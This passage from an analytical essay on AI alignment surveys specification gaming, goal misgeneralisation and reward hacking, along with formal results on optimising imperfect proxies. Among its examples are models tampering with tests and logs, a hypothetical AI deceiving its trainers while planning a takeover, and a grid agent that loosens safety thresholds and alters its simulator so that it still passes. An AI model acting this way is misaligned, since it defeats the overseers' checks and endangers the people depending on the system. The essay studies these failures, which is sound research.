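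Optimisation error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues describe all three terms as never negative. Engineers stop training early because this can produce a model that does better in use than the one that best fits the training data. This exception supports the wider argument because it shows that more optimisation can make the outcome worse even when the loss function is correct.

All of this concerns the loss that the developers wrote down. Maier and colleagues therefore add misspecification, the difference between that loss and the developers' true goal $\mathcal{G}$. The quantity that matters in the end is

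$$\sup_f \mathcal{G}(f) - \mathcal{G}(\hat{f})$$

or how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one on the true goal. A small excess risk puts no limit on it. A robot trained perfectly on the scan count would have no excess risk at all, and it would wave parcels.

Maier and colleagues link specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation almost in passing. They say that estimation error can count as a second source of misspecification, because finite data determines the objective for only some possible inputs. This is the broad reading of premise 1, under which the robot at the sign fails because its specification is incomplete.

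They then argue that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimise general-purpose AI, since nobody can find in advance the point where further optimisation turns harmful. The decomposition alone doesn't support that conclusion. One misclassified photograph is enough to make the excess risk positive, so a positive excess risk is only weak evidence of danger.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to this way of measuring failure because a policy can fall well short of the best one and still be useful. They propose comparing it with a baseline, the value people would get if nobody deployed the system at all. The waving robot and the robot at the fire exit both have a regret of 60 parcels an hour. But the waving robot leaves the warehouse much as it would be without a robot, while the one blocking the fire exit makes it worse.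 Falling below the baseline isn't necessarily a catastrophe, since breaking one vase is enough. To measure how bad things are, Marklund and colleagues use a second reference point, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. A system approaches that level by undoing the benefits people have built up.

### Compression, amplification and co-adaptation

Neither the chain nor the formula includes the overseer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes the overseer in its "proxy compression hypothesis", which attributes reward hacking in language models to three forces.

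The first, objective compression, is the loss of information when an evaluator reduces everything people care about to a score. Many different behaviours receive the same score, so a fabricated proof may do as well as a valid one. Amplification happens when training pushes the model towards whichever of the equally scored behaviours is easiest to produce. Co-adaptation happens when developers retrain the evaluator in response to the model and the model then adapts to the new evaluator. Wang and colleagues argue that this process often leaves the model and evaluator with shared blind spots instead of removing them. Their argument is a version of premise 4 that also explains why the blind spots persist.

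They also arrange exploits in four levels:

- Feature level: the model exaggerates surface traits such as length or politeness.
- Representation level: it reaches an answer by a shortcut and invents the reasoning.
- Evaluator level: it plays to the known biases of its judge.
- Environment level: it interferes with the tests or logs themselves.

Wang and colleagues expect models to move up these levels as they become more capable. The order is doubtful as a general rule, because the digital organisms that "played dead" under test exploited their evaluator without any understanding.

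The hypothesis doesn't cover goal misgeneralisation well. Wang and colleagues list it among terms synonymous or nearly synonymous with reward hacking, yet they define reward hacking as a shift towards outputs with a high proxy score. The robot at the fire exit doesn't fit that definition, because the belt sensor would have given it no reward.

They also call reward hacking an inevitable consequence of optimising under compression, which is too strong. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a single number can preserve the entire ranking needed for a task. If a score is always five points too high, for example, the highest-scoring answer is still the best.

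Wahi also gives a numerical example that puts pressure on premise 3. A model can produce five answers, and two flawed evaluators score them:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True value | Score from evaluator A | Score from evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

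Optimisation here means drawing several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. A single draw has an average true value of 0.31. With evaluator A, drawing eight answers raises the average to 0.68, because answer c usually scores highest. With thousands of draws, the average falls to 0.10, because the rare and nearly worthless answer e almost always appears and is selected. This fits premise 3, since optimisation has led the system to a case too rare for anyone to have checked.

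Evaluator B's mistake concerns answer a, which the model already gives half the time, so anyone who looked at a handful of its outputs would have seen it. Even so, drawing just two answers cuts the average true value to 0.18. Premise 3 should therefore say that optimisation or deployment gives more weight to cases where the proxy and the intention disagree. These cases are often, but not always, unfamiliar.

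A real example from Wahi's work shows the same thing happening without retraining. An automatic process was revising the written instructions for a language model that looked for defects. One revision copied vocabulary that an AI judge favoured, which raised the share of the model's explanations that the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

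### Outer and inner misalignment

Many alignment researchers divide failures into two kinds. In outer misalignment, the training signal doesn't capture what people want. In inner misalignment, the signal is good but the trained system doesn't act accordingly. Researchers usually classify specification gaming as outer misalignment and goal misgeneralisation as inner misalignment. A sharp division would suggest two problems with separate causes.

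In January 2023 Rohin Shah, lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, described a quiz with two scenarios. In the first, an AI is trained to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. It earns a reward each time human programmers merge one, and throughout training they correctly judge which ones are useful. After deployment, the AI builds "human farms" where people must spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements. The second scenario is the same, except that the AI had noticed it was in training and wrote useful code only to win the programmers' trust, while already planning to take over.

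Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers about both scenarios. Most called the first outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment. But the second scenario is the first with more detail, so the first can't be clearly outer if the second is clearly inner.

Whether the failure is inner or outer depends on what the reward was. If it was "how useful the code is, in a programmer's judgement", the farms would have received no reward, and the failure is inner. If it was "whether a programmer clicks merge", the farms would have received a high reward, and the failure is outer. Both descriptions fit every reward the developers gave, so choosing between them requires knowing what reward they would have given in a situation that never came up in training.

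When the reward is a program, an engineer can run it on the new case to see what reward it gives, which is why CoastRunners and the belt sensor are easy to classify. There is no such program when the reward comes from human judgement. Even where someone can work out the missing reward, it had no influence on the system, because training never used it. A reader made this point in reply to Shah, and it is a good reason not to base an explanation of the system's behaviour on that reward.

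Other ways of separating outer from inner failures have similar problems. One is to ask whether the training feedback was bad. Shah notes that this requires a definition of good feedback, and that if good feedback must also penalise useful code written for deceptive reasons, the second scenario becomes an outer failure. *Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests looking for the main cause by asking how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehaviour, but concedes that the rewards and the network's built-in tendencies both contribute to everything a policy does.

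Researchers classify reward tampering differently, which shows how unstable the categories are. Krakovna and Kumar treat it as a gap between the design and its implementation. *Outer vs inner misalignment* puts it in its own category, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) classifies it as a kind of goal misgeneralisation.

All this counts against treating the three failures as separate categories, but not against a common cause. The explanation of the pull-request example is the same whichever label one prefers. The programmers' approval tracked usefulness in the situations that came up during training, but the AI then reached situations where approval no longer tracked usefulness, and approval was the only check on the AI. Confusion over labels isn't evidence for a common cause either, since badly defined terms would produce it anyway.

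### Turner's objection

One response to the four premises is to close the gaps one at a time, first by writing an objective that captures what people want and then by building a system that pursues exactly that objective. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has described outer and inner alignment as the two steps of this plan, not parts one can point to in a finished system. Alex Turner argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* that the plan turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones.

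Turner's first complaint is about the objective. Suppose a designer wants a system that makes diamonds, but trains it to aim for a high score from an evaluator that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. If any plan can fool the evaluator into giving a higher estimate, a capable system has an incentive to look for it. Turner is 95% confident that every such evaluator can be fooled, because the range of possible plans is enormous. The designer then has to stop the system from fooling the evaluator, and would have done better to build a system that aims to make diamonds.

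The second complaint is that nothing in the mathematics of training makes the reward into the system's goal. On Turner's account, each reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and a loss function is like a sculptor's chisel, which doesn't need to resemble the statue. Turner thinks a perfect evaluator can't be necessary, because people came to have human values without adopting the output of one as their goal.

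This is mainly an objection to a remedy, and most of the argument still holds. The boat in CoastRunners didn't have to want a high score, because its circling earned points and training strengthened whatever earned points. But Turner's account changes how premise 1 should be read. If only the rewards given in training shape the network, a flaw in the reward formula has no effect until it changes one of those rewards. If a robot never fools a flawed scan counter during training, the counter trains it just as a correct one would.

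The main question is whether intensive training tends to produce systems that seek a good evaluation for its own sake, and tests of trained models can answer it better than argument can. Turner expects that agents probably won't mainly optimise their reward. If he is right, a designer can accept an imperfect reward and concentrate on what it teaches the model. If models do become reward-seeking, they have reason to look for every error in the evaluator, including errors that never came up in training.

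### Whether the claim is trivial

Any failure is a gap between what someone intended and what happened. The four premises may seem only to restate this at greater length.

Daniel Dewey's *My understanding of the alignment problem* reduces the main dangers to two. "Evaluation breakdown" occurs when a model's behaviour becomes too sophisticated for its evaluator to understand, so the model can score well by hiding bad results. "High-level distribution shift" occurs when the broad situation changes but the basic workings of the world do not, so the model remains competent but may do something quite different from what its designers intended. A commenter objected that everything in the real world shifts all the time, so the idea of distribution shift doesn't narrow anything down.

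Dewey answered that when a model misbehaves in use, usually either it behaved that way in training and nobody noticed, or nobody trained it on a similar enough situation. The commenter objected that any catastrophic misbehaviour would then count as distribution shift by definition, since the model caused no catastrophes in training. The commenter argued that the danger comes from the system's own reasoning, which this label does little to explain. Dewey's statement is hard to dispute largely because its two options cover nearly everything, so it explains little about what has already gone wrong.

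The four premises have slightly more content, because some failures lie outside them. A network may be too small for its task, or a memory chip may fail. Several systems may each behave well alone but cause harm together. In these cases, behaviour departs from intention without any system exploiting a proxy or leaving familiar conditions. But ruling out a few cases doesn't give the claim much content. To have more, it has to predict something that would be surprising if the three failures were unrelated.

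### What the claim predicts

If the argument is right, more optimisation pressure should eventually make the outcome worse. The decline need not be immediate, since evaluator A in Wahi's example improved the results up to eight draws. A score that ranks everything correctly would cause no decline, and the regressional effect alone would make the gains disappointing but would not reverse them. The prediction therefore depends on the claim that real proxies are usually worse than these two cases. Mathematicians have proved conditions under which the decline does and doesn't occur. The prediction would be in doubt if developers kept finding that harder training on plainly flawed rewards continued to improve the results they wanted.

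A second prediction is that failures will gather where checking is thin. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, derive it from a model that the economists Holmström and Milgrom published in 1991, in which employees move effort from work that is hard to measure to work that is easy to measure. An AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, only some of which the evaluator measures. Let $w_i$ be how much the designer values quality $i$, $r_i$ how much the evaluator rewards it, and $\lambda$ the degree to which evaluation drives the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang's distortion index is

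$$D_i = \begin{cases} \lambda\, r_i / w_i + (1-\lambda) & \text{if the evaluator measures quality } i \\ 1-\lambda & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The unmeasured qualities always have the lowest index, so they get the least effort. Suppose the designer of a coding assistant values correctness and readability equally, with $w = 1$ for each. The tests reward correctness with $r = 0.8$ but do not measure readability, and $\lambda = 0.5$. The index is then 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for readability. If the quality of the work rises with the square root of the effort, correctness gets 76% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%.

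Wang and Huang say that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1, but correctness in the example has an index of 0.9 and still gets too much. Effort taken from one quality goes to others, so whether a quality gets too much or too little depends on how its index compares with theirs. With that correction, the index is useful because an engineer can estimate it before release, if the designer can say what each quality is worth.

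The same model predicts that gaming will get worse as AI agents gain more tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, ten tools give 55 qualities and twenty give 210. A team that writes five checks per tool covers 50 of the 55 qualities with ten tools, but only 100 of the 210 with twenty. This assumes that every quality needs its own check, which is pessimistic because one test of the finished work can cover many interactions.

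The third prediction is that a fix at one point will move the failure to another. Wang and Huang compare the history of reward hacking to a game of whack-a-mole, in which each repair brings new gaming along some unmonitored dimension. In their model, the system has a fixed budget of effort. When the evaluator starts to measure readability, the effort spent on it has to come from elsewhere, and neglecting the qualities that are still unmeasured lowers the score least. This explanation depends on the budget being fixed, and a more capable system might improve everything at once.

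Displacement is also easy to infer wrongly. The warehouse engineers found parcels at the fire exit after they fixed the waving, but that sequence alone does not show that the fix caused the second failure. One would need to compare systems with and without the fix and find that the fix made the second failure more common. The prediction of displacement best separates the rival views, because if the three failures were unrelated, fixing one would leave the others as common as before.

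Premise 4 implies that a check helps only if it differs from the proxy in the right way. As Wahi observes, testing a system on new inputs with the same biased judge can reveal that it memorised the old cases, but it won't reveal a trick that works on that judge for any input. Using a second judge on the old inputs may catch the trick but miss the memorisation. A panel of judges can also share a weakness, such as a bias towards long answers.

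### Where the failures differ

The main difficulty for the argument is that the failures need different remedies. Suppose the engineers train the robot in twenty buildings, with the green sign in a different place in each. Carrying parcels to the sign now gets almost no reward, so the robot learns to find the belt, and the broader training data fixes the misgeneralisation. If the engineers use the same twenty buildings but keep the original scan counter as the reward, the robot learns to wave parcels in all of them. More data can't fix the reward, and may even make the waving more reliable.

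Correcting the reward ended the waving but did not fix the problem with the sign, because the reward was already right in every case the robot had seen. Shah says a practical advantage of classifying failures by the feedback in training is that it shows which fix is needed: a better feedback process if the feedback was bad, or more varied training if the feedback was good but the system still behaved badly.

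Failures that share a structure don't necessarily have the same remedy. Calling misgeneralisation a second kind of misspecification, as Maier and colleagues do, hides a difference in remedy that matters to engineers. This difference is clearest when the reward is a fixed formula. If the reward instead comes from a model trained on human judgements, it may be wrong because that model generalised badly, in which case a broader set of judgements can repair it.

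Premise 2 also implies a limit to broader data. To vary the position of the sign, the engineers have to suspect that the sign matters. They might vary the lighting, the floors and the size of the parcels, but never move the sign that the robot had learned to follow. Training in many real buildings chosen at random depends less on the engineers' foresight, but it still covers only the kinds of building that exist at the time.

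## Mathematical results on optimising an imperfect objective

If the three failures share a structure, harder optimisation of a flawed score should eventually make the outcome worse. Researchers can examine that prediction without training a system, by working out what follows from assumptions about the score and the training process.

### A rise followed by a fall

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which optimisation can do harm even though the reward looks informative at first. A language model answers a question in one of three ways. Its proxy reward is a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on true quality and 40% on an irrelevant trait, such as a confident tone.

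| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Irrelevant trait | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| b | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| c | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Answer c is the worst of the three, but it has so much of the irrelevant trait that it earns the highest reward.

Developers usually train a language model to earn more reward while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. With $\pi_0$ for the original policy and $r$ for the reward, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

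$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A small $\beta$ means a weak penalty and therefore more optimisation pressure. Since c's reward is 0.02 higher than a's, training multiplies the odds of c against a by $\exp(0.02/\beta)$. That is 1.2 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and 55 when $\beta$ is 0.005.

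| $\beta$ | Share of answer c | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |

As $\beta$ decreases, the proxy reward keeps rising, while true quality peaks at around $\beta = 0.03$ and then falls below its starting value. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of answer c approaches 1 and true quality drops to 0.4.

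A short formula explains the turning point. With $q$ for true quality, each small increase in $1/\beta$ changes mean quality at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{d(1/\beta)} = \text{Cov}(q, r)$$

This is the covariance of quality and reward over the answers the model currently gives, and it is positive when answers with higher reward tend to be better. The correlation starts at 0.88 because nearly all the answers are a or b, which the reward ranks correctly. Training therefore begins by replacing b with a. Once b has almost gone, the remaining choice is between a and c, which the reward ranks wrongly, so the covariance turns negative. For evaluator B in Wahi's example, the covariance was negative before any optimisation, so even light selection did harm.

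A reviewer who reads 50 of the model's original answers has a $0.98^{50}$ chance, about 36%, of never seeing answer c. In a sample without c, the reward ranks every answer correctly. Wang and colleagues describe a similar sequence in large models, where a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training but no longer does once the model produces unfamiliar outputs. Experiments with reward models have produced curves of the same shape.

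### Proxies that can never mislead

One way to avoid such a fall would be to use only proxies for which it is impossible. In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that few such proxies exist. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. With $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected total of each reward under policy $\pi$, the pair is hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

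$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each room at one point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot works through a fixed list of rooms, because ignoring the kitchen creates some ties but never reverses the owner's ranking.

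That protection disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, and another cleans the kitchen every day and the bedroom every other day. The proxy gives the first policy 0.6 points a day and the second 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. Stochastic policies choose actions with any probabilities. Over the set of all of them, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A policy's expected reward is then a sum,

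$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ counts how often the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with less weight on later visits. Because this sum is linear, each reward divides the space of visit counts into flat, parallel layers of equal value. If one reward's layers tilt relative to the other's, some direction leads up through one set and down through the other. A policy with a little room to move in every direction can take a step that way. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help, because they still have that room.

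The result changes when the robot has a finite set of policies, such as the eight possible lists of rooms. Every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently but still distinguishes some of them. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward into a reward that reverses the order of two policies. Some pair must tie before any pair reverses, so the reward at the first tie ranks some policies equally without reversing any.

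*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. For example, if there are only two policies and they differ in value, a proxy can keep their order, reverse it or make them tie, and none of these is a useful simplification. Even the corrected theorem is little help to a designer, because the construction starts from the true reward.

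Neither theorem clearly covers a large language model. The model samples its text at random, but it has far fewer weights than there are possible texts. The policies it can represent therefore form a lower-dimensional subset of all stochastic policies, and some small changes to a policy would take it outside that subset. Skalse and colleagues describe one such subset with an unhackable proxy and another without one, but they leave the general question open.

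Unhackability is a very demanding standard. A trivial reversal violates it as much as a disaster does. So does a reversal that no training run would find, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change at the cost of a few dirty plates. Gans's reward is hackable, yet moderate training on it improves the answers. Marklund and colleagues point out, in their paper defining catastrophic performance, that one can't tell from a pair's hackability whether the resulting policy will be beneficial or harmful. Skalse and colleagues accept that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, but they also conclude that learned rewards can't be safely optimised, which is more than their theorem supports.

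### Attributes the proxy leaves out

Proving that optimisation does harm requires further assumptions about what the proxy gets wrong. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study incomplete proxies. In their model, people value $L$ attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The designer gives a robot a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, and the robot raises the proxy's value to the highest attainable level.

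If this process settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lowest level. Suppose that an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy score, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the score, so the robot can't have reached the highest score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose none of the four can fall below zero and the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement. If those two start at 3 while diversity and well-being start at 6, utility is 18. Utility would rise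 to 20 if all four were 5, but the system keeps increasing the proxy until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which leaves utility at 14.1.

The damage can also be unlimited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation ends at or below any given level of utility, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when the model satisfies a condition called compactness, which roughly means that any extreme enough state of the world is either impossible or undesirable.

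Updating the proxy can prevent the damage. The designer needs to know each attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

Here $U$ is utility, $C$ measures the use of resources and $s_i$ is the level of attribute $i$. In the recommendation example the sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$. Revenue and engagement start with twice the sensitivity of the other two attributes, so they are the right ones to increase. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and optimising the proxy further can't raise utility.

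Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes improves true utility near the current state. A designer who replaces the proxy often enough can accumulate these improvements. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the designer's reactions and does not waste resources. If the robot could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy, the designer's safest choice would be to switch it off immediately.

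The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak, because the theorem predicts harm only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Neth imagines a world with two goods, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Utility is $x + y$, neither good can fall below zero, and resources limit $2^x + 2^y$ to 20. This world satisfies compactness, but a system that starts with 2 of each good and maximises only happiness ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so utility rises slightly from its original value of 4. Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can fail in those cases too.

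Neth's alternative, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current one. Maximising the proxy must then leave utility lower than it was at the start. The recommendation example meets this condition, because with well-being at zero the highest possible utility is 17.3, less than the initial 18. The condition assumes much of the conclusion, but it lets designers discuss directly whether losing all of some unmeasured good would outweigh any possible gain in the measured ones.

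Neth also doubts that designers can update a proxy as the model requires, because they would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility. Designers who could do that would have little need for a proxy. A more modest plan is to stop optimising when true utility starts to fall. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that is hard to judge when harm is delayed or has other possible causes. The theorems also describe only where optimisation ends, so they do not show how soon the decline will begin.

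### Reward models that pass their tests

When developers train a reward model on human judgements, they can test it on judgements it has not seen. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) find that in most realistic cases a good result on such a test does not guarantee a good policy, even without other problems such as mistakes by the human judges.

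Let $R$ be the true reward, $\hat{R}$ the learned one and $D$ the distribution of examples that developers use to train and test it. The test error is the average gap between the two rewards, as a fraction of the range of $R$, and developers require it to be no more than some small number $\epsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat{R}(s,a) - R(s,a)|}{\text{range}\,R}\right] \le \epsilon$$

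Fluri and colleagues then train a policy to maximise $\hat{R}$ and measure its regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call $D$ safe if every reward model that meets the error limit leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit $L$, and unsafe otherwise. They call a low test error combined with high regret an "error-regret mismatch".

Gans's three answers can show how a mismatch arises. Suppose a reward model scores a and b correctly, at 0.9 and 0.6, but scores c at 0.95 instead of 0.4. Because c makes up only 2% of the data, the average error is $0.02 \times 0.55 = 0.011$, or 2.2% of the range of true quality. The policy that maximises the reward model's score always gives answer c, so its regret is 1.

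The general proof uses the same construction. For any bad policy whose actions are rare in $D$, we can build a reward model that gives those actions the maximum reward and matches the true reward everywhere else. If those actions make up less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data, the reward model passes the test, even though the bad policy is optimal under it.

A sufficiently small test error does guarantee low regret, provided that $D$ gives every action in every situation some probability. As the error approaches zero, $\hat{R}$ has to approach $R$ everywhere, until both rewards have the same best policies. Fluri and colleagues calculate how small an error is small enough:

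$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\text{range}\,J_R}{\text{range}\,R} \cdot \min_{(s,a)} D(s,a) \cdot L$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\text{range}\,J_R$ is the difference in total true reward between the best and worst policies. For a single question with a single answer, the limit is the probability of the rarest answer in the data times $L/\sqrt{2}$. If the rarest answer makes up 2% of the data and regret must stay below 0.5, the average error must be under 0.7%. If the rarest answer has a one-in-a-billion probability, the error must be under about one in three billion at the same regret limit. A better proof could relax this limit on the error by at most a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

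More varied data doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the permitted error is $\epsilon$ and there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies, each covering a separate part of the space of situations and actions. Their shares of the data can't add up to more than one, so however developers collect the data, at least one of these policies has a share of $\epsilon$ or less, and the distribution is unsafe. If the permitted error is 1%, a hundred such policies are enough to make every distribution unsafe.

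In a summary of the paper, lead author Lukas Fluri argues that chatbots may well be in this position. A chatbot can explain how to build a bomb in many languages and formats, for instance with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model may correctly penalise ordinary versions of the answer but give a high score to one in a rare format, and training can then teach the chatbot to use that format.

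The KL penalty doesn't remove the risk. Developers usually collect their comparisons from the original model. Fluri and colleagues prove that this data is unsafe if, for every prompt, the original model gives some bad answer a small enough probability above zero. For an answer with original probability $p$ to take about half of the new policy's output, its reward must exceed that of the other answers by about $\beta \ln(1/p)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $p$ at one in a billion, that is only about 2.1. The penalty offers so little protection because, as an answer becomes rarer, its weight in the test falls in direct proportion to $p$, while the error needed to overcome the penalty grows only logarithmically.

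A policy that games a learned reward exploits the reward model's brittle generalisation, and these results show how that can happen even when the reward model has tested well. The distribution shift comes from optimising the policy, rather than from an outside change such as the warehouse robot's move to a new building. It also goes in the worst direction, towards whatever the reward model overrates. In the terms used by Maier and colleagues, the policy's misspecification is the reward model's estimation error, which is the closest formal link between two of the three failures.

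The held-out test is a form of oversight, and it misses the error because its examples come from the same distribution as the training data. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) similarly treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator instead of the agents. But the link to generalisation applies only to evaluators that learn. The score in CoastRunners was a fixed formula that worked the same way in the lagoon as on the course, so specification gaming doesn't always involve brittle generalisation.

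The same reasoning suggests a more useful test. Let $\hat{\pi}$ be the trained policy and $\pi^*$ the best one. If the reward model estimates the total reward of both policies to within $\delta$, then

$$J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\hat{\pi}) \le 2\delta$$

because the reward model ranks $\hat{\pi}$ at least as high as $\pi^*$. Its accuracy on the original data doesn't enter the calculation. Developers can check one side of this condition by judging fresh outputs from the trained policy, but they can't sample from a best policy that they don't know.

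These results all concern the worst case. A data distribution counts as unsafe if a single bad reward model could pass the test, even if training is unlikely to produce that model. Lukas Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory suggests, and calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. The results establish that a reward model's low test error alone does not guarantee a good policy, but only experiments can show how often real reward models fail this way.

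### Catastrophe through competence

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study when a flawed objective leads to catastrophe. They use two reference points, similar to those in their paper defining catastrophic performance. The contemporary value $V_0$ is the best that a policy can achieve with no information about its environment or what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will fall over, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value $\overline{V}$ is the best result of expertly maximising a reward that has nothing to do with human preferences. A superintelligent robot with such a reward might rearrange the world beyond recognition. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where $\overline{V}$ is close to zero and $V_0$ is well above it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below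 a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

In this model, an agent needs great competence to cause a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get a single change accepted, but a highly capable one could loosen the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which would reduce outages, and alter the simulator so that its code still passed the tests. These changes would put the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

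Their main theorem concerns how much a designer would have to tell the agent to prevent this. The designer specifies a proxy reward $\hat{r}$ once, before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns everything about the environment and finds the policy that maximises $\hat{r}$. Suppose that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent of one another and of which outcomes the agent can bring about. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward $r^*$:

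$$\mathbb{I}(r^*; \hat{r}) \ge \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(V^\dagger \,\middle\|\, \overline{V} + \overline{\sigma}/2\right)$$

The left side is a number of bits. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The term $\overline{\sigma}$ is the spread of results from maximising an unrelated reward. The last factor is the KL divergence between two biased coins whose chances of heads are the numbers in the brackets.

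A simple case shows why the bound takes this form. All outcomes are divided at random into $1/p_{\text{att}}$ groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the proxy has to pick out a safe outcome in every group. Each choice takes a certain number of bits, so the total is that number multiplied by $1/p_{\text{att}}$.

The amount of information required depends on the parameter values. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\overline{V} + \overline{\sigma}/2 = 0.01$, each group needs about 2.3 bits. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a billion, the total is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a small file but a great deal of human feedback. Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger total, millions or billions of terabytes, by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. Their estimate is informal and doesn't follow from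 the theorem.

The independence assumption matters just as much. Under it, learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about any other, whereas people and neural networks constantly generalise between similar cases. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes grouped into cells, with the same reward throughout each cell. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable, in which case generalising within a cell doesn't reduce the bound. But this depends on how broad the cells are. If human preferences divided outcomes into a few large cells, such as "the lights stay on", a capable agent could almost always reach a given cell, so $p_{\text{att}}$ would be near one and the bound would shrink to a few bits.

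The paper also proves that limiting an agent's capability can make a flawed proxy useful. If a KL penalty keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies, then for any nonzero amount of information, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure beats $V_0$. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. It requires only that some of the best uninformed policies occasionally turn out better than others, so that the agent has something to choose between. The law guarantees that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but it doesn't show how to find them.

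### How closely real training fits the theorems

The theorems make different assumptions about training:

| Result | Does training reach the best proxy score? | Does the proxy stay fixed? | Does reward depend only on outcomes? |
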